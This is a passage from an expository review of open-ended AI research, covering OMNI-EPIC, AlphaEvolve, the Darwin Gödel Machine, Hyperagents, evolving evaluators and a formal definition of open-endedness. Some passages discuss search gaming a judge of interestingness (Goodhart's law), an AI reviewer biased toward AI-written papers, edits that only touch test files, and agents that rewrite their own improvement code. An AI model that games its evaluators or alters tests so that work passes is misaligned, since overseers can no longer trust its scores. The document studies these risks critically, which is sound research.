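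Training is slow, so Faldor and colleagues also did a longer run of 200 iterations without it, assuming that every task could be solved. The tasks spread from the original bridge, stairs and football goal to moving obstacles, deliveries and rescues. This shows how varied the proposals can be, but not that any agent could learn them. Some neighbouring tasks also look rather alike. Several involve fetching an object and bringing it back, and differ in the layout of the world, the number of objects or the time limit. Faldor and colleagues describe these as interesting variations, while OMNI's tests had treated collecting more wood as boring. A new layout may well require new skills, but it isn't obvious how different a task must be to count as interesting.

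### What the ablations and the human ratings measured

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with two other versions, one without an archive and one without a model of interestingness. To make the second version, they removed the request for interesting tasks from the prompts and skipped the novelty check.

They first measured the variety of the tasks by turning each task's description and code into a list of numbers, compressing these lists to two dimensions, and counting how many cells of a grid the tasks filled. The full system filled significantly more cells than either reduced version in three runs of each version, all without training.

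They then ran each version five times with training and measured progress with ANNECS-OMNI, a variant of POET's ANNECS measure that counts a task only if a foundation model also judges it interesting compared with the tasks already solved. The full system again scored significantly higher, and its count was still rising when the runs ended.

The second comparison is partly circular, because the full system selects tasks with the same kind of judgement that the measure uses to score them. The grid measure avoids this, but it measures how different the tasks are, which doesn't show that they are interesting, since every frame of a noisy television is different too. So the ablations are good evidence that the archive and the model of interestingness increase variety, but it is less clear whether people would find the tasks more interesting.

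Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people whether the robot had completed its tasks, but not whether the tasks were interesting. The participants agreed with the automatic check 72.7 percent of the time. Some tasks recorded as successes in the archive may therefore have been failures, and the system uses these records to decide what the robot is ready for next.

### Darwin completeness

Clune calls an environment encoding Darwin complete if it can express any possible learning environment. POET's encodings fall well short of this because mutating them can never produce a door, a ball or another player.

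Code can describe a task along with its scoring rule. For example, one program might put a robot, a ball and a moving target in a room and reward the robot for hitting the target with the ball. Changing a few lines so that the robot loses points for a hit creates a different task, in which it has to steer the ball around the target. Python can in principle express any computation, so it can describe any environment that a computer can simulate, as well as logic puzzles and mathematical problems.

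OMNI-EPIC isn't Darwin complete in practice because its programs run inside one physics simulator, PyBullet, and are limited to what it can simulate. Faldor and colleagues suggest letting the system install or modify other simulators, or write its own, which would need more capable foundation models.

Even a truly Darwin-complete encoding would guarantee only that every possible environment is somewhere in the search space. A random string of Python almost never runs, and most programs that do run aren't worth learning from. The more environments an encoding can express, the more the system depends on how it chooses among them, and OMNI-EPIC relies on a language model for that choice. The agents also limit OMNI-EPIC, which trains a separate specialist for each task, as POET does. Faldor and colleagues present no evidence that these specialists can do other tasks.

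### Generated worlds and harder goals

Clune's other candidate for a Darwin-complete encoding is a neural network that generates a world directly. Google DeepMind's Genie, from 2024, learned from unlabelled online videos. It turns a description, photograph or sketch into a scene that a user can move around in, and generates each new frame in response to the user's actions. Its successor, Genie 2, generates three-dimensional scenes. Clune's slides show SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions, in a Genie 2 world, where it walks through whichever of three doors it is told to without extra training. Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates worlds that respond in real time and stay consistent for a few minutes.

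Clune suggests combining these models with open-ended algorithms, so that the algorithm describes a world and the model generates it. This would remove the need for a hand-built simulator, and the worlds could look much more like real places. But a demonstration with three doors is still far from such a system. A program also has exact information about its world, so OMNI-EPIC can check whether the ball crossed the line. A generated world provides only images, so another model has to judge from them whether the agent succeeded. In 2024, Faldor and colleagues tried such models and found them too inaccurate. Newer models may do better, but every error would affect what the agent learns.

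Open-ended agents can also stall when each new task takes longer to learn. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven et al., 2025) argues that this is the usual obstacle, because later goals tend to require longer and longer sequences of actions. In its system, a language model breaks a goal into smaller ones, and a small, fast network carries them out. Once the network has mastered a goal, the language model can use it as a single skill. An agent in Crafter could learn to gather wood this way and then treat gathering wood as one step towards making a tool. HERAKLES takes its goals as given, so it complements OMNI, which selects interesting ones.

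### How reliable is a language model's taste?

Research gives mixed support to OMNI's central assumption that language models can judge what people find interesting. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared 12 language models' ratings of how interesting mathematical problems are with ratings from people, including 48 participants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Agreement varied between models. In a comparison with volunteers recruited online, one family of models matched people's ratings of interest more closely, while the other families better matched their ratings of difficulty. A model that can tell whether a task is too hard may therefore still be poor at judging whether it is interesting.

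*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models' ratings of responses to questions with no single right answer matched human ratings less well when the human raters disagreed with each other. This is a concern for open-ended search because people often disagree about which new ideas are promising, and a stepping stone may look pointless to most of them.

The judgements can also be noisy. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), a study of surprising text, reports that a language model scored the same passage 5.24 one night and 4.48 the next. With a cut-off of 5, the passage would have passed the first time and failed the second. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC both rely on such yes-or-no verdicts. Random errors are probably tolerable, because a system that discards one good task can propose another like it, and asking the model several times reduces the errors. A consistent bias is worse, since it would remove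 the same kind of task every time.

Asking several models doesn't necessarily reveal such a bias. In *AlienBench* (2026), three models judged how far descriptions of imaginary alien creatures departed from familiar anatomy. The judges agreed closely, with a reliability score of 0.913, where 1 is perfect agreement. They scored people's creatures below those of the worst language model. Perhaps the people were less inventive, or put their effort into something the scoring didn't cover. The judges' agreement doesn't show which explanation is right. Also, a creature with more unusual features isn't always more interesting.

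### Gaming the judge and wearing it out

Zhang and colleagues expect a model of interestingness to fail if a system optimises against it hard enough, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A task generator trained to produce tasks that the model rates as interesting might learn to produce tasks that only sound interesting. The Innovation Engine's image classifier had the same weakness.

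OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use the judge's verdicts only to filter tasks, which puts less pressure on the judge than training the generator on them would. But filtering still selects for the judge's mistakes, because dull tasks that it wrongly accepts stay in the archive and become examples for later proposals. These mistakes have more time to build up in a longer run.

Zhang and colleagues propose correcting the judge with human feedback. People would rate some of the tasks, and researchers would use the ratings to retrain the model as often as necessary. Companies train chatbots on people's preferences in a similar way, and the method would probably catch obvious failures. But a system meant to run indefinitely would need people to keep rating its tasks, and they would find this harder as the tasks moved further from anything they knew.

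The judge might also fail without being gamed. A language model may rate only a limited stock of ideas as interesting, and a long run could use them up. In the rebuilt Picbreeder, the models that replaced the site's visitors kept returning to the same kinds of images. They had no equivalent of OMNI-EPIC's check against the archive, which would reject some repeats but wouldn't supply new ideas.

Faldor and colleagues reply that the archive can keep the system producing new tasks. Each discovery changes the prompt, and a model prompted with a growing collection of new tasks may be able to judge and extend that collection well beyond its training data. They concede that OMNI-EPIC might be reproducing environments from that data, which they can't rule out, although they searched online and didn't find the same ones. They add that even copies would be useful for training. This is a reasonable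 answer for an agent that still has most human skills to learn, but it leaves open whether human taste would eventually confine the system to human ideas.

The experiments are too short to show whether the archive has this effect. The runs with training produced a few dozen tasks at most, and in the run of 200 iterations, every task was assumed to be solvable. A better test would be to train agents through thousands of tasks and have people compare early tasks with late ones without knowing which were which. If people found the late tasks just as interesting, and the agents had learned them, this would be good evidence that the judge can keep picking interesting tasks.

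## Can AI agents improve by growing an archive of programs?

Random mutation works on neural networks because a small change to one weight usually changes the behaviour only a little. A small change to a program is more likely to break it. For example, changing a random character in a line that adds a price to a running total will probably crash the program. The program then scores nothing, whether it was one character away from working or a thousand.

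A language model might instead subtract a discount or skip items that are out of stock. Many of these edits don't improve the program, but it still runs, so the search can compare the edited versions. Before language models, researchers who evolved programs had to write the mutation rules by hand. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaEvolve* that such rules are hard to design and may miss what matters in a particular problem.

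In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), a language model mutated programs for simulated robots. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and scores the result. The evaluator catches the plausible but false answers that language models often produce. FunSearch evolved one function at a time, at most 10 to 20 lines long, and needed millions of attempts from fairly small models.

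### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. It can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines, uses stronger language models, and needs only thousands of attempts. The user supplies a simple working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then runs this loop:

1. Draw a parent program from the database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
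2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background the user has added, such as equations or papers.
3. Have a language model propose changes, each consisting of a block of code to find and a block to replace it with.
4. Apply the changes and run the new program through the evaluator, starting with easy tests so that bad programs drop out early.
5. Store promising programs in the database with their scores and output.

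The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", separate populations that evolve side by side. Two Gemini 2.0 models wrote the changes. The faster one produced most of the ideas, and the stronger one made fewer but better suggestions.

In many of the mathematical problems, the evolved program searches for the answer rather than containing it. Novikov and colleagues gave each program the best construction found so far and a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs tended to be good at making large gains from a random start, and later ones at fine-tuning.

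AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices the standard way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and it also works on larger matrices by treating blocks of numbers as single entries, so the savings grow with matrix size. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they can't be extended to larger matrices in this way. AlphaEvolve took 15 mutations to develop the search program that found its new methods.

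| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for two 4×4 complex matrices | 49 | 48 |
| Multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×6 matrix | 93 | 90 |
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Total radius of 26 circles packed into a square | 2.6340 | 2.6358 |

Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources on average. Another of its programs sped up an operation used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

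Novikov and colleagues tested whether the database helped by running a version that gave the language model the same initial program every time. That version did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and the touching spheres, averaged over three runs. They also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one measure they cared about. Programs that do well on different measures probably work in different ways, so the language model gets more varied examples.

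AlphaEvolve isn't open-ended by itself, because it only searches for programs that score higher on a goal set by a person. But it does show that an archive and a language model can together produce new and useful programs.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

AlphaEvolve's own code stays the same however good the programs it evolves become. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the programs in the archive are coding agents, and they do the editing themselves. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the code that gives the model tools and controls what it does next.

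The name comes from *Goedel Machines*, in which Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach for real software. A new testing tool, for example, might help one language model and confuse another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with an experiment. They started from one simple agent, which could run commands and overwrite whole files, and repeated these steps:

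1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. Give another language model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. The model proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software developer.
3. Have the parent carry out the request on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. In the experiments on SWE-bench, a set of real faults and requests from open-source Python projects, the strongest agents got another 140.
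5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise, discard it.

If an agent solves a share a of its tasks and has n working children, its weight in the first step is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

The first factor rises with the score, and the second falls with each child. In this example, the archive has three agents.

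| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of being the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 45% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 53% |
| C | 20% | 9 | 0.005 | 2% |

Agent B is much weaker than agent A but is the most likely to become a parent, because no other agent has been built from it yet. Agent C still has a small chance. Only an agent with a perfect score can never become a parent.

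The main run on SWE-bench lasted 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. All the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and could change only the code around it. They learned to view selected lines of a file and replace short passages instead of whole files. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best one. One change made an agent try again if its solution was empty or altered only the project's test files.

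The best agent solved 50.0 percent of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the initial one. OpenHands, the best human-designed, open-source agent checked by the benchmark's organisers, solved 51.0 percent of the same 200 tasks with the same language model. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents used a different model, o3-mini, for those exercises.

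### Runs without the archive

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions. The Polyglot scores here come from the 50 tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The initial agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, parent is always the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

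The version without an archive is a weak comparison, because a single bad edit handicaps every later agent. A more natural alternative is to always build on the best agent, and the full system beat that method by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. The method resembles SICA, a self-improving coding agent whose best version makes the next improvement, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

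These gaps may be partly due to chance. On 50 Polyglot tasks, the difference between 38 and 30 percent is four tasks. The full system's result is fairly stable, averaging 40.7 percent over three Polyglot runs with a standard deviation of 2.3, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs for the reduced versions. The full system also cost more, at about $22,000 for a two-week run on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 each for the version without an archive and the one in which the initial agent made all the edits. Better agents cost more to run, and promising ones go on to more tests. The comparisons therefore don't show what the reduced versions could have done with the same money.

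The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent supports keeping weaker agents. Two of its ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but each had a later descendant that was better than all of its predecessors. A search that always built on the best agent would probably have abandoned that line.

These dips could be real, in which case the weaker agents were stepping stones, or they could be bad luck. On 60 tasks, an agent that would solve 40 percent in the long run will often score anywhere from 34 to 46 percent. Even if the dips are bad luck, an archive is useful because it stops the search from throwing out a good agent after an unlucky test. But this benefit differs from the one in the maze or Picbreeder, and running more tests would provide it too.

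There is stronger evidence that the agents got better at editing themselves. About 51 percent of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the initial agent made all the edits.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent can score well on a benchmark and still produce poor descendants. It might have a trick that works on the benchmark but code so tangled that every further edit breaks something. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper from the Saudi university KAUST with Schmidhuber among its authors, reports that an agent's own score is an unreliable guide to how good its descendants will be. The method instead estimates an agent's potential from its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, by dividing the number of tasks the clade has solved by the number it has attempted.

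| Agent | Its own results | Its two children | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20, 4 of 20 | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Y | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20, 13 of 20 | 33 of 60 (55%) |

Y is the more promising parent, even though X has the better score. To allow for uncertainty, the program draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its clade's success rate. The distribution is wider if the clade has attempted few tasks. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent, so the program sometimes picks an agent from a little-tested clade.

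The system also chooses at each step whether to create a new agent or test an existing one on one more task, so it doesn't have to give every agent a full set of tests. It outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot and used less processor time. Its designers also prove that, under certain assumptions, a search with access to the true value of this measure could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's original machine. In practice, a search can only estimate that value from a limited number of tests, so the proof explains the choice of measure but doesn't guarantee that the system's edits are improvements.

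### Editing the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for finding improvements, and the agents can't change them. The system also assumes that agents get better at editing themselves as they get better at their tasks. This assumption makes sense for programming but not for most other work, since getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at editing code.

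In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits both the task agent and itself. The archive works much as before. They ran each method five times on two jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to learn to walk forward during the search, and to raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives median test scores.

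| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Same, with instructions rewritten by hand for these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The rise in paper-review scores from zero to 0.710 overstates the improvement. The initial agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and 0.710 is a moderate result because a coin toss would be right half the time. The difference between Hyperagents and the hand-customised version was not statistically significant. However, Hyperagents had to work out what people had supplied to that version, and in the robot test they nearly always found that jumping works better than standing tall.

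On Polyglot, a coding benchmark where the original system's assumption holds, Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent. Editing the improvement procedure seems to extend the method to new kinds of work more than it helps with coding.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether what the meta agents had learned would help on a new task. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 attempts to create a task agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The initial meta agent made no progress in its median run. The evolved ones produced much better graders, and nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent rather than the task agent that came with it. The meta agents had added features that help improve almost any program, such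 as a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions performed.

This is the most direct evidence so far that such a system can become better at improving things. Zhang and colleagues say the results do not establish improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit. Their language models were frozen, the tasks were fixed, and in the main experiments people still set the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to programs that learn how to solve optimisation problems.

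### Evaluators that evolve too

All of these systems need a fixed way to score agents. That is a problem for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a paper, and for benchmarks that agents have nearly solved. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) lets the evaluators evolve as well. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

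If the evaluator changed constantly, scores from different times wouldn't be comparable, so the system divides the search into periods:

1. Within a period, one frozen evaluator grades every agent.
2. Meanwhile, new evaluators evolve alongside the agents. The system tests them on examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the period, a new evaluator takes over if it does better on those examples than the current one.
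4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents and grades them again when it needs to.

Iacob and colleagues compared this with a strong alternative that combined the editable agents of *Hyperagents*, the clade-based search and fixed evaluators. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, they evolved a code reviewer along with the coding agent, so the search could use the reviewer's judgments as well as test results. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra, with the coding agents set to low reasoning effort, so the model did little thinking before it answered. They then tested the best agents at higher reasoning effort on tasks the search had not used.

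| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra in a simple agent | Search with fixed evaluator | Search with evolving reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The difference on Polyglot was smaller, 71.7 against 69.9 percent. The method also helped with robot rewards, where the training task changed instead of the evaluator. The robot first walked normally, then had to get past an obstacle that grew. All five searches produced robots that could jump, compared with three of five when the task stayed the same.

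On paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 percent of the new system's papers and 21.8 percent of those from the fixed-evaluator search. With about equal amounts of search, the new system's rate was 38.8 percent. Two of the reviewers came from earlier work, and both also preferred the new papers, although one of them accepted only 5 percent. No human reviewers took part, so the higher acceptance rate may reflect better papers or just papers that appeal more to AI reviewers.

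Iacob and colleagues found a bias of this kind in the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. That reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. They corrected the bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and judged 80 percent of the labelled papers correctly.

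On mathematical proofs, the best evolved prover had a higher average grade than a human-designed pipeline, 4.33 against 4.07 out of 7, but it earned full marks less often. Without the system's own grader on the panel, the two scored about the same.

### Does simpler sampling do as well?

A language model can also produce many programs without an archive, and one of them may be good enough. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this with two methods in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Random sampling asks the model for a program many times and keeps the best one. Sequential sampling asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, and asks for another batch. Neither method favors higher-scoring programs when generating new ones.

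They compared these methods mainly with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, each method had a $20 budget, models from the Gemini 2.5 family, and the same prompts with little expert advice. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimisation problems, with 50 programs per method. Sequential sampling also beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions.

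This is strong evidence that such systems' elaborate rules for choosing and combining programs often add little. It is weaker evidence against building on earlier results, because sequential sampling does that too. The searches were also short, and Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem. They expect the same result with larger budgets, and cite a later study in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

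The two simple methods weren't enough for one problem in their test, which was to fit as many spheres as possible around a central sphere in 11 dimensions, all touching it. Both methods found arrangements of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593. The comparison isn't fair, because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. But this was also one of the two problems on which Novikov and colleagues had found that the database helped. These results would make sense if an archive matters most for problems that take many successive improvements. Neither team tested this by running sequential sampling with AlphaEvolve's budget.

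Human input to the search made a bigger difference. ShinkaEvolve found a particular good packing in all three runs with expert hints about packing circles, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482. *CodeEvolve* (2025) provides similar evidence about language models. Its system beat AlphaEvolve's best reported result on a circle-packing problem with three different models and no retuning, and a small open model also did so with extra time.

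According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve needed many months to find the constraints and scoring that led it to valid solutions. Gideoni and colleagues call systems like AlphaEvolve a "confined" form of open-endedness, because the search can't change the parts of the problem that matter most. This criticism applies less to systems like OMNI-EPIC, which write their own tasks.

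Gideoni and colleagues tested searches for scaffolds on competition mathematics, though they did not test the Darwin Gödel Machine. The scaffolds found by random sampling and by two search systems, ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, all did worse on new problems than a simple hand-written rule of asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had tested each scaffold on too few questions and picked ones that scored well by luck. When the researchers retested the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly, random sampling found one about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

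Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on self-editing agents: making many separate edits to the initial agent, testing them carefully, and keeping the best. Another useful comparison would be to give the initial agent several attempts at each task, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents do this themselves.

### Fitting the benchmark

The search picks the highest scorer out of dozens of agents, so some of that agent's success will be luck or will depend on the particular tasks used in the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 16.5 on the full benchmark. The model that proposed improvements also had access to the hidden tests for the SWE-bench task the agent had failed. Zhang and colleagues looked through the logs and edits and found no sign that agents had memorised answers.

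They also tried the best agents with other language models and on the other benchmark.

| Agent evolved on | Test | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
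| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent from the SWE-bench run had clearly learned something general, since its gains carried over to new models and a new benchmark. The Polyglot agent's gains nearly vanished with other models, so it had probably learned mostly how to use o3-mini well.

### A frozen model and fixed tests

None of these agents changed the language model inside them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the Darwin Gödel Machine, and suggest that later versions could rewrite the code that trains the model. On DeepSWE, the best evolved agent beat the simple one by 13.3 points at low effort, but by only 2.7 points at high effort. The agent from the fixed-evaluator search did slightly worse than the simple one at high effort. Much of the scaffolds' benefit at low effort may come from checking and planning that the model does itself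 when it thinks for longer.

A scaffold can help a stronger model more than a weaker one. In the first row of the table above, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more from the evolved agent than the model used in the search did. But the initial agent's tools were very basic, and a capable model can do little with an editor that only replaces whole files. A good scaffold may remove obstacles like this without raising the limit set by the model.

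AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Gemini, the model family it runs on, by 1 percent, which makes the next Gemini cheaper to train but not more capable. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks already cost about $350, and a search needs dozens of attempts. A system that retrained its model would cost much more per attempt.

Fixed tests are another limit, because once an agent solves every task in a benchmark, its score can't show which further changes are improvements. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve together with the agents, as POET did with obstacle courses. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves the evaluators instead, but still checks them against a fixed set of human judgements. Without this check, agents and evaluators could drift towards work that people wouldn't consider good. But the check also means that the search still depends on people for examples of good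 work, much as OMNI's judge would depend on human feedback.

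## How could one show that a system is open-ended?

Enhanced POET and OMNI-EPIC were still producing new tasks when their runs ended, but this doesn't show that they would have continued. To call a system open-ended, researchers need a definition of what it has to keep doing and a way to check this in a limited time.

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a system open-ended for a given observer if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. Several recent papers use this definition, including *ROTATE* (2025), which applies it to a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners.

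### Novelty and learnability

The observer sees the artifacts one at a time and tries to predict later ones. After seeing the first t artifacts, it predicts artifact T. Its loss, ℓ(t,T), is a measure of how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t,T)] is the average loss once chance is taken into account. The definition has two conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]. However much the observer has seen, something further ahead is always harder to predict.
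- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]. Seeing more artifacts always makes a given later one easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who follows another lab's papers. The losses might look like this:

| Papers read | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 | Paper 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | – | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | – | – | 1 | 4 |
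| 4 | – | – | – | 3 |

Novelty requires that each paper in a row is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. Paper 4 is easier to predict than paper 3, but this doesn't violate the requirement because paper 5 is harder than both. Some later paper must then be harder than paper 5. Learnability requires the loss to fall at every step down a column.

A television showing static fails the novelty condition. The observer gradually learns how often each shade of grey appears, so the losses fall down the columns. But no future frame is harder to predict than any other, so the losses stay flat along each row. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, randomly chosen kind of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier kinds contain no clues about the next one. The losses then stop falling down the columns, and the system fails the learnability condition.

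### Different observers and time horizons

The same system can be open-ended to one observer but not to another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs unpredictable but could never learn from them. An engineering student would find them novel and learnable, while a superintelligent alien might understand them all and find nothing new. Similarly, a program that teaches itself Go would never surprise an oracle who knew the perfect strategy. An average player might be surprised early on but unable to learn from the program's later, stranger play.

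An observer's memory also affects whether they find a system open-ended. A person reading harder and harder Wikipedia articles might find them open-ended for years, but would eventually start forgetting earlier ones. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule. Reading more would then no longer make the next article easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues therefore call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon. No system can meet this definition literally, because the last artifact before the horizon has no later one to exceed it. A usable version would need a looser requirement, such as an upward trend. They also suggest relaxing learnability, so that a longer history only has to be unlikely to make predictions worse. This seems necessary, because under the strict version a single unhelpful paper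 would disqualify the lab.

Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness in terms of compression. The observer encodes each artifact as a string of bits, using patterns in earlier artifacts to shorten it. The encoding may leave out details the observer doesn't care about. Novelty means that some later artifact always needs a longer string, and learnability means that a longer history always makes the string shorter. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that the two versions of the definition are equivalent under suitable conditions, but they can differ. In the original version, a loss that rises forever without reaching 2, as in 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, is enough for novelty. In the compression version, the string length has to grow without limit because it is a whole number.

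### Four systems

Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, by treating its successive versions during training as its artifacts. The later versions made winning moves that professionals would have thought unlikely, and people who studied its play improved their results. This is evidence that people can learn from AlphaGo, but it doesn't show that they got better at predicting its next version. Go also has a perfect strategy, so AlphaGo can't keep improving forever.

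AdA, the agent DeepMind trained on billions of small games, kept gaining abilities that a person might not have predicted, but the gains levelled off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues call AdA open-ended within that time horizon and attribute the limit to the range of tasks and the size of the agent's network.

POET's obstacle courses count as novel because mutation keeps changing them, and as learnable because each mutation is small, so a course can be predicted well from its ancestors. Hughes and colleagues, like POET's designers, expect the system to eventually run out of new terrain.

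Their negative example is a foundation model trained on a fixed set of data. An observer who can model that data will eventually have nothing left to learn from the model's output, as with the static. But few people could model a large part of the internet, and Hughes and colleagues accept that such a model may seem open-ended to a person whose memory fills up before the material runs out. However, they judge AlphaGo from a human's point of view and the foundation model from that of an observer with far greater abilities. The Go oracle would not find AlphaGo open-ended either. With human observers in both cases, the contrast is much weaker, though Hughes and colleagues argue that a model's limits show up in narrower subjects, such as tasks that require planning.

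### A program that passes and does nothing interesting

Suppose a program tosses a coin once a second and prints all the results so far. The first artifact might be 1, the second 10, the third 101 and the fourth 1011. Someone who has seen t artifacts knows the first t digits of artifact T and has to guess the rest. If each unknown digit adds one bit to the loss, the loss is T − t.

| Artifacts seen | Artifact 4 | Artifact 5 | Artifact 6 |
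|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The losses rise along every row and fall down every column forever, so the program is open-ended by this definition, although it produces nothing of interest. The static didn't meet the definition because old frames were useless for predicting new ones. Here each artifact contains all the earlier ones, so the observer can memorise old noise and use it to predict later artifacts.

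Other dull processes pass too, such as a random walk. If someone steps left or right after each coin toss, and the loss is the squared error in predicting their position, the expected loss is again T − t. This weakens the case for POET, because a random walk also combines unpredictable changes with small steps. If nothing limited the height of the stumps, a program that mutated courses at random and never trained an agent could pass for the same reasons.

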